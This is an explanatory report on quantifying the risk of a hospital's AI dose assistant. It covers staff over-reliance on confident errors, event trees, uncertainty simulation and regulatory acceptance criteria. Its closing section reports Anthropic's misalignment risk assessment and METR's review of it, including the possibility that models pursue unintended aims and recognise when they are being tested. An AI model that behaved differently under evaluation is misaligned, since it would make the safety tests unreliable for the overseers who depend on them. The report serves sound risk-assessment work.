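The hospital cannot replace this measurement with a survey of how much staff trust the assistant. With feedback, the unsure students rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them still followed it. Higher trust also doesn't always change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but that those advised by AI made donations similar to those of people who had human advice or none. A donation has no right answer, so this is weak evidence about doses, but it is a reason not to infer actions from ratings.

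People don't always check a chatbot's answers, even when they can. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot that was right on three questions and wrong on three, let them use any other source, and recorded the web pages they visited. Participants still relied too much on the chatbot. Some checked everything and others checked nothing, and this depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the answers. A warm conversational style made people more likely to agree with wrong answers. People who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but people who searched the web did not.

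### When deferring is reasonable

Following an assistant without checking is not always a mistake. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy, and their data partly support this. In Study 1, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people with access to it still solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged over right and wrong advice, compared with 45.8% for people without it.

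The case for deferring is stronger with a better system. Suppose nurses working unaided would make a dangerous error on 3% of the questions they now ask the assistant. Accepting every answer would then reduce dangerous errors from 6,000 a year to 2,400. A nurse who spent two minutes looking up each dose would find about one dangerous error in every 83 answers, which would take nearly three hours of checking. On a busy ward, she may reasonably decide that this time is better spent on her patients.

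That is a good argument for using the assistant, but it undermines the claim that her review is a safeguard. If the assessor thinks nurses are right to defer, the assessment should use an error acceptance rate close to 100%. The hospital needs separate evidence for the claims that the assistant is more accurate than its staff and that staff catch the assistant's errors.

Experiments with puzzles and film trivia may also reveal little about professionals. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers, with a few cents or nothing at stake. Clinicians have training, can see the patient and are accountable for their decisions. Earlier automation research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues found that people rely less on a faulty aid when others hold them accountable for accuracy.

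Jones and colleagues' results suggest that expertise helps mainly when it gives someone a firm, correct answer of their own. Across their experiments, students and other participants who started with the right answer adopted the assistant's wrong one about 60% of the time when they were 90% confident, compared with 82% when they were 50% confident. People who rated themselves more expert in a subject were more accurate in it but no harder to persuade, while people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion better.

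People can rely too much on AI even when the questions are medical. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people with access to AI checked other sources less and did worse on medical questions than people without it. This result may not apply to medical staff. A pharmacist who already knows the usual dose may catch far more errors than these participants did, while a nurse who asks because she does not know the dose is more like the unsure students. The hospital should measure staff who already know the answer separately from those who don't.

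### Measuring acceptance on the wards

The hospital can run a simulation in which 100 nurses each work through 40 routine questions with the assistant. One of the 40 answers is dangerously wrong. The wrong answers should be plausible ones that the assistant gave in the earlier test. They have to be rare because if half the answers were wrong, as in several of the experiments above, nurses might notice the pattern and check everything.

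Suppose 50 of the 100 nurses act on the wrong answer. The error acceptance rate is then 50%, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%. If the assistant gives 2,400 dangerous answers a year, staff would act on about 1,200 of them, with a range of 960 to 1,440 from the uncertainty about acceptance alone.

The number of nurses matters more than the number of wrong answers. Ten nurses who each saw ten wrong answers would also have produced 100 results. But if some nurses always check and others never do, one nurse's results resemble each other, just as repeated runs of one question do. If the correlation between results from the same nurse were 0.6, the 100 results would be worth about 16 independent ones, and the interval would run from about 25% to 75%.

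The simulation should also record how often nurses reject right answers. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people rejected 7% of the right answers they saw. At that rate, nurses would reject about 14,000 right answers a year, nearly six times the number of dangerous answers. If each rejection led to a call to the pharmacy, the pharmacists might become too busy to take the important calls seriously.

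Nurses who know that they are in a simulation may be more careful, so the measured acceptance rate is probably too low. The hospital can compare it with real behaviour. The pharmacists already check 100 live answers a week, and at an error rate of 1.2% they will find about 62 dangerous ones in a year. The patient's record shows what dose the nurse gave in each case. This sample is small and takes a year to collect, but it comes from ordinary shifts. When the pharmacists find a dangerous answer in time to protect the patient, they must intervene, so they should record what the nurse had decided before they intervened.

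### When trust rises as errors fall

An error acceptance rate can go out of date even if nobody changes the wards. Suppose nurses are wary when the assistant arrives and accept only 20% of its dangerous answers. The supplier then improves the model twice, and the nurses become less wary each time:

| Version | Error rate | Dangerous answers a year | Error acceptance rate | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
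| At launch | 1.2% | 2,400 | 20% | 480 |
| After one update | 0.6% | 1,200 | 40% | 480 |
| After two updates | 0.3% | 600 | 80% | 480 |

After the second update, the assistant makes a quarter as many errors as it did originally, but patients are no safer. An assessor who still used the original acceptance rate of 20% would expect staff to act on 120 dangerous answers a year, when the true number is 480.

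Rising trust can completely cancel an improvement in the model's accuracy only if staff were already catching many errors. If nurses accept 80% of dangerous answers at launch, they act on 1,920 of 2,400 a year. Halving the error rate leaves 1,200 dangerous answers, so even if nurses accepted every one, the number they act on would fall by more than a third. Making the model more accurate therefore reduces harm more dependably on wards where review is weak.

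There is little direct evidence that trust grows in this way. Jones and colleagues expected a record of right answers to increase reliance, but people relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation, and their reliance mostly changed only when feedback revealed errors. Participants had five short conversations in one session, so the study is weak evidence about months of daily use. However, a more accurate assistant does give staff fewer chances to learn caution. A nurse who asks 400 questions a year receives about five dangerous answers at an error rate of 1.2%, but only about one at 0.3%, and she may not recognise it. The hospital should therefore repeat the simulation after a large improvement in accuracy, as well as after any change to the interface or its warnings.

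## Combining the estimates into a risk figure

The hospital has estimated how often the assistant gives a dangerous answer and how often staff act on one. To find out how many patients this harms, it also needs the chance that a wrong dose hurts the patient who receives it. An event tree puts the steps in order:

| Step | Chance | Yes, per year | No, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff ask a question | | 200,000 | |
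| The answer is dangerously wrong | 1.2% | 2,400 | 197,600 |
| Staff act on it | 80% | 1,920 | 480 |
| The patient comes to harm | 5% | 96 | 1,824 |

In one line, 200,000 × 0.012 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 96 harms a year.

The 1.2% comes from the test in "Measuring a failure rate when answers vary". The 80% comes from a puzzle experiment in "Measuring how often users accept confident errors" and is a placeholder until the hospital has measured its own staff. The 5% and its range are invented. The section "Deciding how much risk and uncertainty to accept" covers whether 96 harms a year is acceptable.

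None of the three percentages is certain. Suppose the error rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.0%, the acceptance rate from 20% to 90%, and the chance of harm from 2% to 10%. The tree gives about 3 harms a year with every factor at its lowest and 360 with every factor at its highest. The top of each range is about five times the bottom (4.5 times for acceptance), so the three factors contribute about equally to the spread.

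### What a simulation gives

The range from 3 to 360 is too wide to be a 95% range. If the factors are independent and each has a 2.5% chance of lying above its range, all three lie above their ranges only once in 64,000 cases (0.025³).

A Monte Carlo simulation takes this into account. A computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats the process thousands of times. The hospital has to choose the distribution for each factor. Here, each central value is the median, values have a 2.5% chance of falling beyond each end of the range, and each side of the median follows half a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

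| Method | Harms a year |
|---|---|
| Central values multiplied | 96 |
| Simulation, median | about 70 |
| Simulation, mean | about 80 |
| Simulation, 95% range | about 13 to 210 |
| Extremes multiplied | 3 to 360 |

The median is below 96 because the factors could be further below their central values than above them. The acceptance rate, for example, could be 60 percentage points lower but only 10 higher. A hospital would therefore be wrong to report 96 as its median estimate, even though 96 is the product of its best guesses.

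The simulation also helps the hospital decide what to measure next. If the hospital tested 100 nurses and found an acceptance rate of 50%, with a range of 40% to 60%, the product of the central values would fall to 60 and the 95% range would become about 14 to 145. If it instead learned that the error rate was exactly 1.2%, the 95% range would be about 18 to 185. Either result would reduce the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom from about 16 to about 10.

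### Chance and lack of knowledge

Even if the hospital knew the long-run average was 96 harms a year, the count would vary from year to year. Under the Poisson distribution, it would lie between about 77 and 115 in 95% of years. Statisticians call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty. The much wider range of 13 to 210 reflects epistemic uncertainty, which here is the hospital's lack of knowledge about the true average.

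Testing more answers reduces uncertainty about the true error rate, but not the chance variation in next year's count. Running the simulation more times reduces neither. A million draws give smoother percentiles than a thousand, but they are based on the same guesses about acceptance and harm.

A simulation with two loops separates lack of knowledge from chance. The outer loop draws a possible long-run average, and the inner loop draws yearly counts around it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), which applies such methods to AI-assisted cyberattacks, uses only the outer loop to keep its model simple. Omitting the inner loop would make little difference to the hospital's total, where most of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, but it would matter for rare outcomes. If an average of 2 of the 96 harms a year were fatal, about one year in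 seven would pass without a death, and the hospital could wrongly take such a year as evidence that the system was safe.

### When failures occur together

Multiplying average rates is correct only if staff are as likely to accept a wrong answer to one question as to another. Hard questions can mislead both the model and the person checking it. Suppose that a fifth of questions are hard, and that nurses are good at spotting errors on the rest:

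| Questions | Share | Error rate | Dangerous answers | Acceptance rate | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 4.8% | 1,920 | 80% | 1,536 |
| Other | 80% | 0.3% | 480 | 5% | 24 |
| All | 100% | 1.2% | 2,400 | 65% | 1,560 |

If the hospital tested its nurses with wrong answers spread evenly over all questions, it would measure an acceptance rate of 20% (0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 5%). It would then predict that nurses would act on 480 dangerous answers, resulting in 24 harms. The true figures are 1,560 and 78, because most of the assistant's errors occur on questions where nurses are least able to catch them. Testing nurses with the assistant's actual errors, in their natural proportions, would give the correct rate of 65%.

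Dependence adds less harm when acceptance is already high. At 80%, it can at most raise acceptance to 100% and harms from 96 to 120. The low figures in the hospital's range depend on careful reviewers, and therefore on the assumption that reviewers do not share the model's weaknesses.

Researchers often assume that human and AI errors are independent. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), a paper on combining human and AI decisions, starts from this assumption and notes that it is common in the field, but also that shared failure modes can change the result substantially. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an older model by Eckhardt and Lee in which separately written programs fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. The paper concludes that a human reviewer's independence from a machine should be measured, and that a badly organised review easily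 destroys it.

The few available measurements suggest that people share fewer errors with models than models share with each other. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to detect synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. The correlation between any two models' correctness was 0.66 to 0.84, but between people and a model it was 0.26 to 0.34. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

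Human and model errors can also be negatively correlated. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), the kinds of question that people found hardest tended to be easier for models (a correlation of −0.64 across 19 subcategories), although the questions were written to make models fail. If nurses were strongest where the assistant was weakest, multiplying the averages would overstate the harm. But people in these studies judged images or answered questions for themselves, whereas a nurse would already have read the assistant's confident wrong dose. The results therefore do not justify assuming independence on a ward.

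The simplest remedy is to split the event tree by difficulty, as in the table above, and add up the branches. For more complicated cases, analysts use a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events whose probability it affects. "Hard question" would have one arrow to "wrong answer" and another to "staff accept it". If analysts know that two quantities move together but not why, they can use a copula, a function that links two distributions without changing either.

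The errors in the hospital's estimates can also be correlated. If the same optimistic team estimated all three factors, all three may be too low. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the 95% range would be the full 3 to 360.

### Asking experts

The hospital can't ethically measure the chance of harm by giving patients wrong doses, so it may have to ask clinicians for estimates. Structured expert elicitation is meant to limit the biases in those estimates. Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them, and then revise them privately. The analysts combine the revised estimates. To reduce overconfidence, each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range.

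Averaging experts' estimates hides their disagreement. Suppose one toxicologist puts the chance of harm at 2% and another at 10%. Their average of 6% implies 115 harms a year, but the first estimate implies 38 and the second 192. In each run of their simulation, Murray and colleagues take all the values from one randomly chosen expert, which preserves such disagreement and keeps a consistently pessimistic expert's judgements together.

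Expert elicitation is slow. Murray and colleagues report that one cyberattack model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so they also tried language models in the role of experts. The models' estimates were consistent with each other but closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts. An AI system's estimates of AI risk may also have the same blind spots as the system being assessed.

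### Frameworks for advanced AI

For general-purpose AI, assessors have far less data than the hospital. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask them to choose bands instead of exact numbers. Severity has six bands, from at least one death (or $10 million in damage) to at least 500 million deaths. Likelihood has nine, most of them spanning a factor of ten. Assessors trace a path from a feature of the AI system to a harm, and estimate each step given the steps before it. In a simplified case:

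P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. If the dose assistant caused about two deaths a year, it would be in the lowest severity band and the highest likelihood band, which gives a risk level of 4.

Assessors use judgement when they choose the scenarios, decide how far a test result applies to real use, and pick the bands. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified. The final report card shows the highest level found in each area, because averaging could hide a serious risk. As a result, ten scenarios at level 4 score the same as one. A separate table lists how many scenarios fall into each combination of bands.

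Murray and colleagues aim to estimate the probability that damage will exceed a stated amount. For the hospital, the equivalent is a little over a one in four chance of more than 100 harms a year. In their cyberattack models, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. Experts estimate how these quantities would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Benchmark scores therefore affect the result only through the experts' opinion of what the scores imply.

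In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) review how five industries use risk models, but do not calculate a risk themselves. They find that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements. For example, an airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. They recommend the same combination for advanced AI, but acknowledge that current AI models are too opaque to support firm guarantees.

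*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these works, lists unsolved problems, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. One problem is that most current models assume, with little justification, that the quantities they combine are independent. Five quantities form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities form 45, so adding detail quickly creates more relationships than anyone can estimate. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, so this criticism comes partly from people who build the models.

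### Frequent minor harm and rare severe harm

Multiplying the scores in an FMEA can rank a severe failure below a milder one. It can also hide the difference between frequent minor harm and rare severe harm. For example, a mild rash that scores 2 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 5 for detection has the same product, 90, as a fatal overdose that scores 9, 2 and 5.

The event tree avoids this if each kind of harm has its own branch. The hospital found no tenfold overdoses in its test of 3,000 answers, but that result is consistent with up to 200 a year. If staff acted on 80% of them and 20% of those patients suffered severe harm (another invented figure), there could be up to 32 severe harms a year. This figure is an upper limit and should be listed separately, next to the 96.

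The risk levels of Wisakanto and colleagues have a milder form of the same weakness. An almost certain single death scores 4, as does a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of at least 40,000 deaths. But the table gives extra weight to the most severe harms, so even a 1 in 100 million chance of a global catastrophe scores 6. The assessors also record the original likelihood and severity bands, so readers can tell apart risks with the same score.

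### Are the numbers worth having?

Critics argue that such figures look more precise than they are. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially exact-looking ones. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, does not accept probabilistic risk assessments as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them. It requires facts that inspectors can check, such as measurements and test results. Jackson and colleagues add that a more detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy when its inputs are poor.

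Defenders reply that a verdict without numbers rests on the same assumptions but leaves them unstated. An assessor who calls the risk low because nurses check the answers has assumed an acceptance rate. If the assessor writes down 20%, a colleague can object that it should be 80%. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of a tenfold increase is easier to prove wrong than a prediction of a "significant" one. Wisakanto and colleagues say their bands are meant to give a defensible order of magnitude without spurious precision.

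This is a good answer to the charge of false precision, provided the hospital reports "about 13 to 210" and explains where the range comes from. It does not answer the objection that the figure leaves out every failure nobody thought of. The hospital's tree has no branch for loss of skill, for example, so simulating it would not reveal the resulting harms. Suppose the assistant is unavailable for ten days a year, and nurses who have come to rely on it make dangerous errors on 6% of doses instead of 3%. With 548 questions a day, a 5% chance of harm from each error, and no second check, that adds about 8 harms a year.

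Analysts can add a "leak" term for causes that the model omits. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, but acknowledged that they may have missed some paths to harm. Participants in the workshop suggested that many current models in effect give lower bounds on risk. Such a model is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, but it can still show which safeguard would help most, since two models may rank safeguards the same way even if their risk totals differ.

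Unlike anyone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe, the hospital can compare its prediction with what happens. An average of 96 harms a year is 8 a month. If staff recognise a quarter of harms within 90 days, the hospital should expect to have recorded about 2 harms from each month's answers by then. The illustration in "Estimating harms that appear late" had 10 recorded harms, which implies 480 a year, more than the tree gives even with every factor at its highest. A hospital with that record should conclude that the tree lacks a branch, or that one of its ranges or the delay curve is wrong.

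## Deciding how much risk and uncertainty to accept

The event tree estimates that the hospital will have 96 harms a year. The hospital should judge whether that is acceptable by a rule it set before seeing the estimate. Engineers already use several such rules, and each requires different evidence.

### Safety integrity levels

The safety standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions, meaning the jobs of protective devices such as the warmer's cut-out. The grade is called a safety integrity level (SIL), and each level has a band for how often the function may fail dangerously:

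| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

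The warmer needs its cut-out about once in ten years. The cut-out fails 1 time in 100 when it is needed, and that failure rate is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

Staff use the dose assistant 548 times a day, so the hourly figures apply to it. Its 1.2% rate of dangerous answers would also fall within SIL 1 under the per-demand figures, but at this level of use it means a dangerous answer about every four hours, roughly 27,000 times the SIL 1 limit. To meet the limit, the assistant could give only one dangerous answer in about 11 years. By the zero-failure bound, the hospital would need nearly 7 million answers without a failure to show that the assistant meets it.

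Drift is a more serious obstacle than non-determinism, because testers can average over runs but a silent update invalidates the claim. IEC 61508 also prescribes software development techniques, which become stricter at higher levels. They require engineers to write a specification and inspect the program against it, and nobody can inspect a language model's weights that way. The small program that blocks doses above the formulary maximum is a much better candidate for a SIL, but the hospital needs another criterion for the assistant itself.

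### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard engineers call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). HSE guidance from 2001 gives rough limits for a person's yearly risk of death. A risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the employer must add any safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

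Suppose staff use the assistant for 40,000 patients a year, and 2 of the 96 harms are fatal. Each patient's risk of death is then 1 in 20,000, which falls between the two limits. HSE wrote those limits for industrial hazards, so they are only a guide for a hospital.

Suppose an extra check would cost £300,000 a year and prevent 10 harms, which the hospital values at £20,000 each. The cost is 1.5 times the benefit. HSE gives no fixed ratio for gross disproportion, but 1.5 would probably be too low to count, so the hospital should add the check.

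That conclusion depends on the total number of harms, which is uncertain. Assuming the check prevents the same share of harms whatever the total, it would cost about 11 times its benefit if the assistant causes 13 harms a year, but less than its benefit if the assistant causes 210. Rough estimates are enough for an ALARP decision only when the costs and benefits are so far apart that the uncertainty doesn't change the answer. For example, a check with the same effect that cost £5,000 would be worth adding at either end of the range.

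The verdict also becomes outdated as better models reach the market. If the supplier releases a model with half the error rate at the same price, the hospital will struggle to argue that switching is impracticable, even though its own system has not changed.

### At least as safe as what it replaces

French railway engineers use a rule known as GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. To apply such a rule, the hospital needs to know what staff would do without the assistant. They would look up doses in the formulary, do the arithmetic or phone the pharmacy, and would sometimes make mistakes.

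At the 3% unaided error rate assumed earlier, nurses would make 6,000 dangerous errors a year. If a second nurse caught half of them, 3,000 wrong doses would remain, causing 150 harms a year at a 5% chance of harm. The figure for the assistant is 96, but that leaves out indirect harms. If nurses reject 7% of its right answers and work out those doses themselves, their own errors cause about 10 more harms. Outages add a few, bringing the total to about 110 with the assistant, compared with 150 without it.

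Some of the uncertainty cancels when the hospital compares the assistant with current practice. Nobody knows whether a wrong dose harms 2% of patients or 10%, but the same rate applies to both. Excluding indirect harms, the assistant causes 38 harms and current practice causes 60 if the rate is 2%, or 192 and 300 if it is 10%. The hospital can therefore be more confident that the assistant is safer than current practice than that it causes fewer than 100 harms. This holds only if the assistant's errors are about as severe as the nurses'. If the assistant makes more tenfold errors, the two need different harm rates instead of a shared 5%.

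This kind of evidence is easier to produce for a language model than evidence for a SIL. Nurses and the assistant answer the same questions, and pharmacists judge the answers without knowing who gave them. After an update, the hospital retests only the assistant.

The choice of baseline can still mislead in several ways:

- An overall comparison can hide a group that does worse. If neonatal nurses make dangerous errors on 2% of doses and the assistant on 5%, newborns lose while the average patient gains.
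- Current practice may not be the best alternative. An ordinary dose calculator without a language model might cause fewer harms than either.
- The assistant can weaken its own competition. If nurses lose practice and their error rate rises to 6%, the assistant will look twice as good by comparison.

The baseline from before launch is the right one for judging whether the assistant has made patients safer. But the hospital has to use its nurses' current skills as the baseline when deciding whether to switch the assistant off tomorrow.

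### The limit and the confidence required

Any numerical criterion needs two thresholds, and people often merge them. One is the amount of risk that is tolerable. The other is how confident the hospital must be that the true risk is below that amount. Suppose the hospital sets a limit of 100 harms a year from the assistant's wrong answers:

| Figure the hospital compares with 100 | Value | Result |
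|---|---|---|
| Central values multiplied | 96 | Pass |
| Mean of the simulation | about 80 | Pass |
| Top of the simulation's 95% range | about 210 | Fail |
| Highest values multiplied | 360 | Fail |

The assistant and the limit are the same in every row. In the simulation, the chance of more than 100 harms was a little over one in four, so the assistant passes if the hospital requires 70% confidence and fails if it requires 80%. If a policy sets only a limit of 100 harms a year, whoever chooses the required confidence decides whether the assistant passes.

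The required confidence should depend on the cost of each mistake. The hospital can use an assistant it should have withheld, or withhold one it should have used. On average, using it does less harm when the hospital's confidence that the assistant is the better choice exceeds

harm from wrongly using it / (harm from wrongly using it + harm from wrongly withholding it).

If wrongly using the system is as bad as wrongly withholding it, 50% confidence that the risk is acceptable is enough. The customary 95% makes sense if wrongly using it is 19 times as bad. Few people who write 95% into a policy have made this comparison, though the ratio may be right for a system that could kill many people.

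The formula is easier to apply if we reduce the simulation to two cases that keep the same mean. There is a 75% chance that the assistant causes 50 harms a year and a 25% chance that it causes 170. If current practice causes 150, wrongly using the assistant leads to 20 extra harms a year and wrongly withholding it leads to 100. The hospital then needs only 17% confidence that the assistant causes fewer harms than current practice, and it has 75%. If current practice causes 90, the same mistakes lead to 80 and 40 extra harms a year, and the hospital needs 67% confidence.

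By this reasoning, a hospital that demanded 95% confidence that an AI system would cause fewer than 100 harms would keep an existing practice that causes 150. There are still reasons for an absolute limit. The figure of 150 is an estimate, and people with a system to sell or a project to defend can easily inflate it. Errors by AI systems can also occur together. If 100 hospitals use the same assistant, one bad update can produce the same wrong dose in all of them on the same morning, whereas nurses in different hospitals mostly make their mistakes separately.

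### When to decide and when to test more

A hospital can reasonably base a decision on an estimate when the harm is limited, staff would notice it quickly, the hospital can withdraw the system, and patients also lose something by waiting. The assistant's ordinary wrong doses come fairly close to meeting these conditions, except for those whose effects take months to appear.

The hospital needs to base its decision about tenfold overdoses on the upper bound of their rate. It found none in 3,000 answers, so its estimate is zero, but the estimate would also have been zero after ten clean answers. A rule based on the estimate would therefore reward suppliers for testing as little as possible. Under a rule based on the upper bound, a supplier with ten clean answers has to keep testing, because the rate could still be as high as about 26%. The drawback is that the hospital will turn away some safe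 systems whose suppliers cannot afford enough tests.

More testing is worthwhile only if some possible result would change the decision. In the two-case example, a perfect test would reveal whether the assistant causes 50 harms or 170, and the hospital would then choose the better option:

| Harms a year without the assistant | Best choice now | Expected harms now | Expected harms after a perfect test | Most a test could save |
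|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Use | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 150 | Use | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| 90 | Use | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 70 | Withhold | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| 40 | Withhold | 40 | 40 | 0 |

A test has no value for this decision at 200, where the assistant is better in both cases, or at 40, where it is worse in both. A test is most valuable when the choice is close. Real tests leave some doubt, so they save less than the table shows, and the hospital still has to weigh the saving against the pharmacists' time.

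Waiting for results can also cause harm. If current practice causes 150 harms a year, withholding the assistant during a three-month test leads to about 17 extra harms on average, more than the test could prevent in a year. In that case, the hospital should test the assistant while staff use it. But it should wait if a single failure could be catastrophic, or if staff would lose the skills they need to return to current practice.

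### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets out a process for deciding how much risk to accept but gives no numerical limit. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, mainly the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. It must repeat the process throughout the system's life, using data from monitoring after sale.

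The article requires that the risk remaining from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has already defined. A supplier of the dose assistant therefore could not choose a limit of 100 after getting a test result of 96. But the article sets no limit itself and does not specify a required level of confidence.

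The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses including exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and safety components in products such as surgical robots. The dose assistant might count as high-risk if regulators treated it as a medical device.

None of these obligations applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendment has been in force since 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The obligations will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026.

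### The draft standard prEN 18228

The draft standard prEN 18228, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is meant to give providers the details of risk management. The May 2026 text, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), treats risk as having two components, the probability and severity of harm. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has separate procedures for setting the criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk.

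There is a good case for leaving the levels open. The same standard has to cover exam scoring and surgical robots, and no single number would suit both. ISO 14971 has long left the levels to manufacturers of medical devices. A fixed number would also become too lenient as systems improved. CEN-CENELEC instead has providers take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. It is also doubtful whether a technical committee should decide how many injuries the public must accept.

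The objection is that providers set the limit they then have to meet. Two suppliers could sell the same dose assistant, one with a limit of 100 harms a year and the other 300, and both could follow the process correctly. The choice of limit matters legally because, under the Act, a system that meets a harmonised standard (one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal) is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements.

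How the committees work has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a 27 November request for more openness.

Leaving the levels open is defensible if customers can see what the supplier chose. A hospital could then compare suppliers' limits and ask how confident each supplier is of meeting its own. The two-part definition of risk leaves out that confidence, so a supplier can multiply its best guess at probability by severity and report 96 without telling the hospital that the figure might be 13 or 210.

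The draft, prEN 18228, is still some way from adoption. Public comment in Germany ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the entry for the draft from DIN, the German standards body. A related draft on quality management gives some idea of the pace. It failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. A standard on that subject came out in October and was then the only harmonised standard available under the Act, according to the European Parliament. At the same speed, prEN 18228 would appear around August 2027, about four months before the first high-risk rules apply.

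### Fundamental rights

Probability and severity work better for assessing risks of injury than risks to rights. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on a European standards forum, Prinzie gives the example of an AI system that wrongly rejects a student and so may infringe the right to education. She points out that methods for setting an acceptable residual risk exist for health and safety but are lacking for fundamental rights, and that a system's benefits typically cannot compensate for an infringement.

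The dose assistant could raise the same problem. Suppose it reduces total harms from 150 to 96 but makes three times as many errors for patients of one ethnic group, because developers tested it mainly on others. It passes the comparative criterion, but a patient from that group can still complain of discrimination, and pointing to the 54 harms avoided elsewhere does not answer the complaint.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows many rights to be limited, but only if the limitation has a basis in law, respects the essence of the right, and is necessary and proportionate. Showing this requires reasons. A frequency such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000" can be part of the argument about proportionality, but it cannot replace those reasons.

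ETUC describes a December 2025 guide by the Danish Institute for Human Rights and a European centre for non-profit law. Organisations using the guide discuss the severity and likelihood of harm to rights with the people who may be affected. CEN-CENELEC includes an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights. The hospital's safest course is to treat unequal error rates as a separate criterion that a good overall result cannot offset.

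### A low estimate with weak evidence

Assessments of the most advanced models also show a gap between a low risk estimate and justified confidence in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its main claims include that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely".

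In October, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as their best guess that the risk was low as of July. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. In the hospital example, this corresponds to an assistant whose central estimate of risk is acceptable but whose upper bound is too high.

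A clean test result lowers the estimated risk only a little when the tests often miss the problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. If the tests would catch it 99% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.1%. If they would catch it half the time, the chance falls only to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but real tests may also miss problems. Anthropic lists, among the limitations of its assessment, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

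The reviewers' estimate was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason would no longer hold for a more capable successor, even if its alignment were no worse, so the verdict needs an expiry date as much as the hospital's does.

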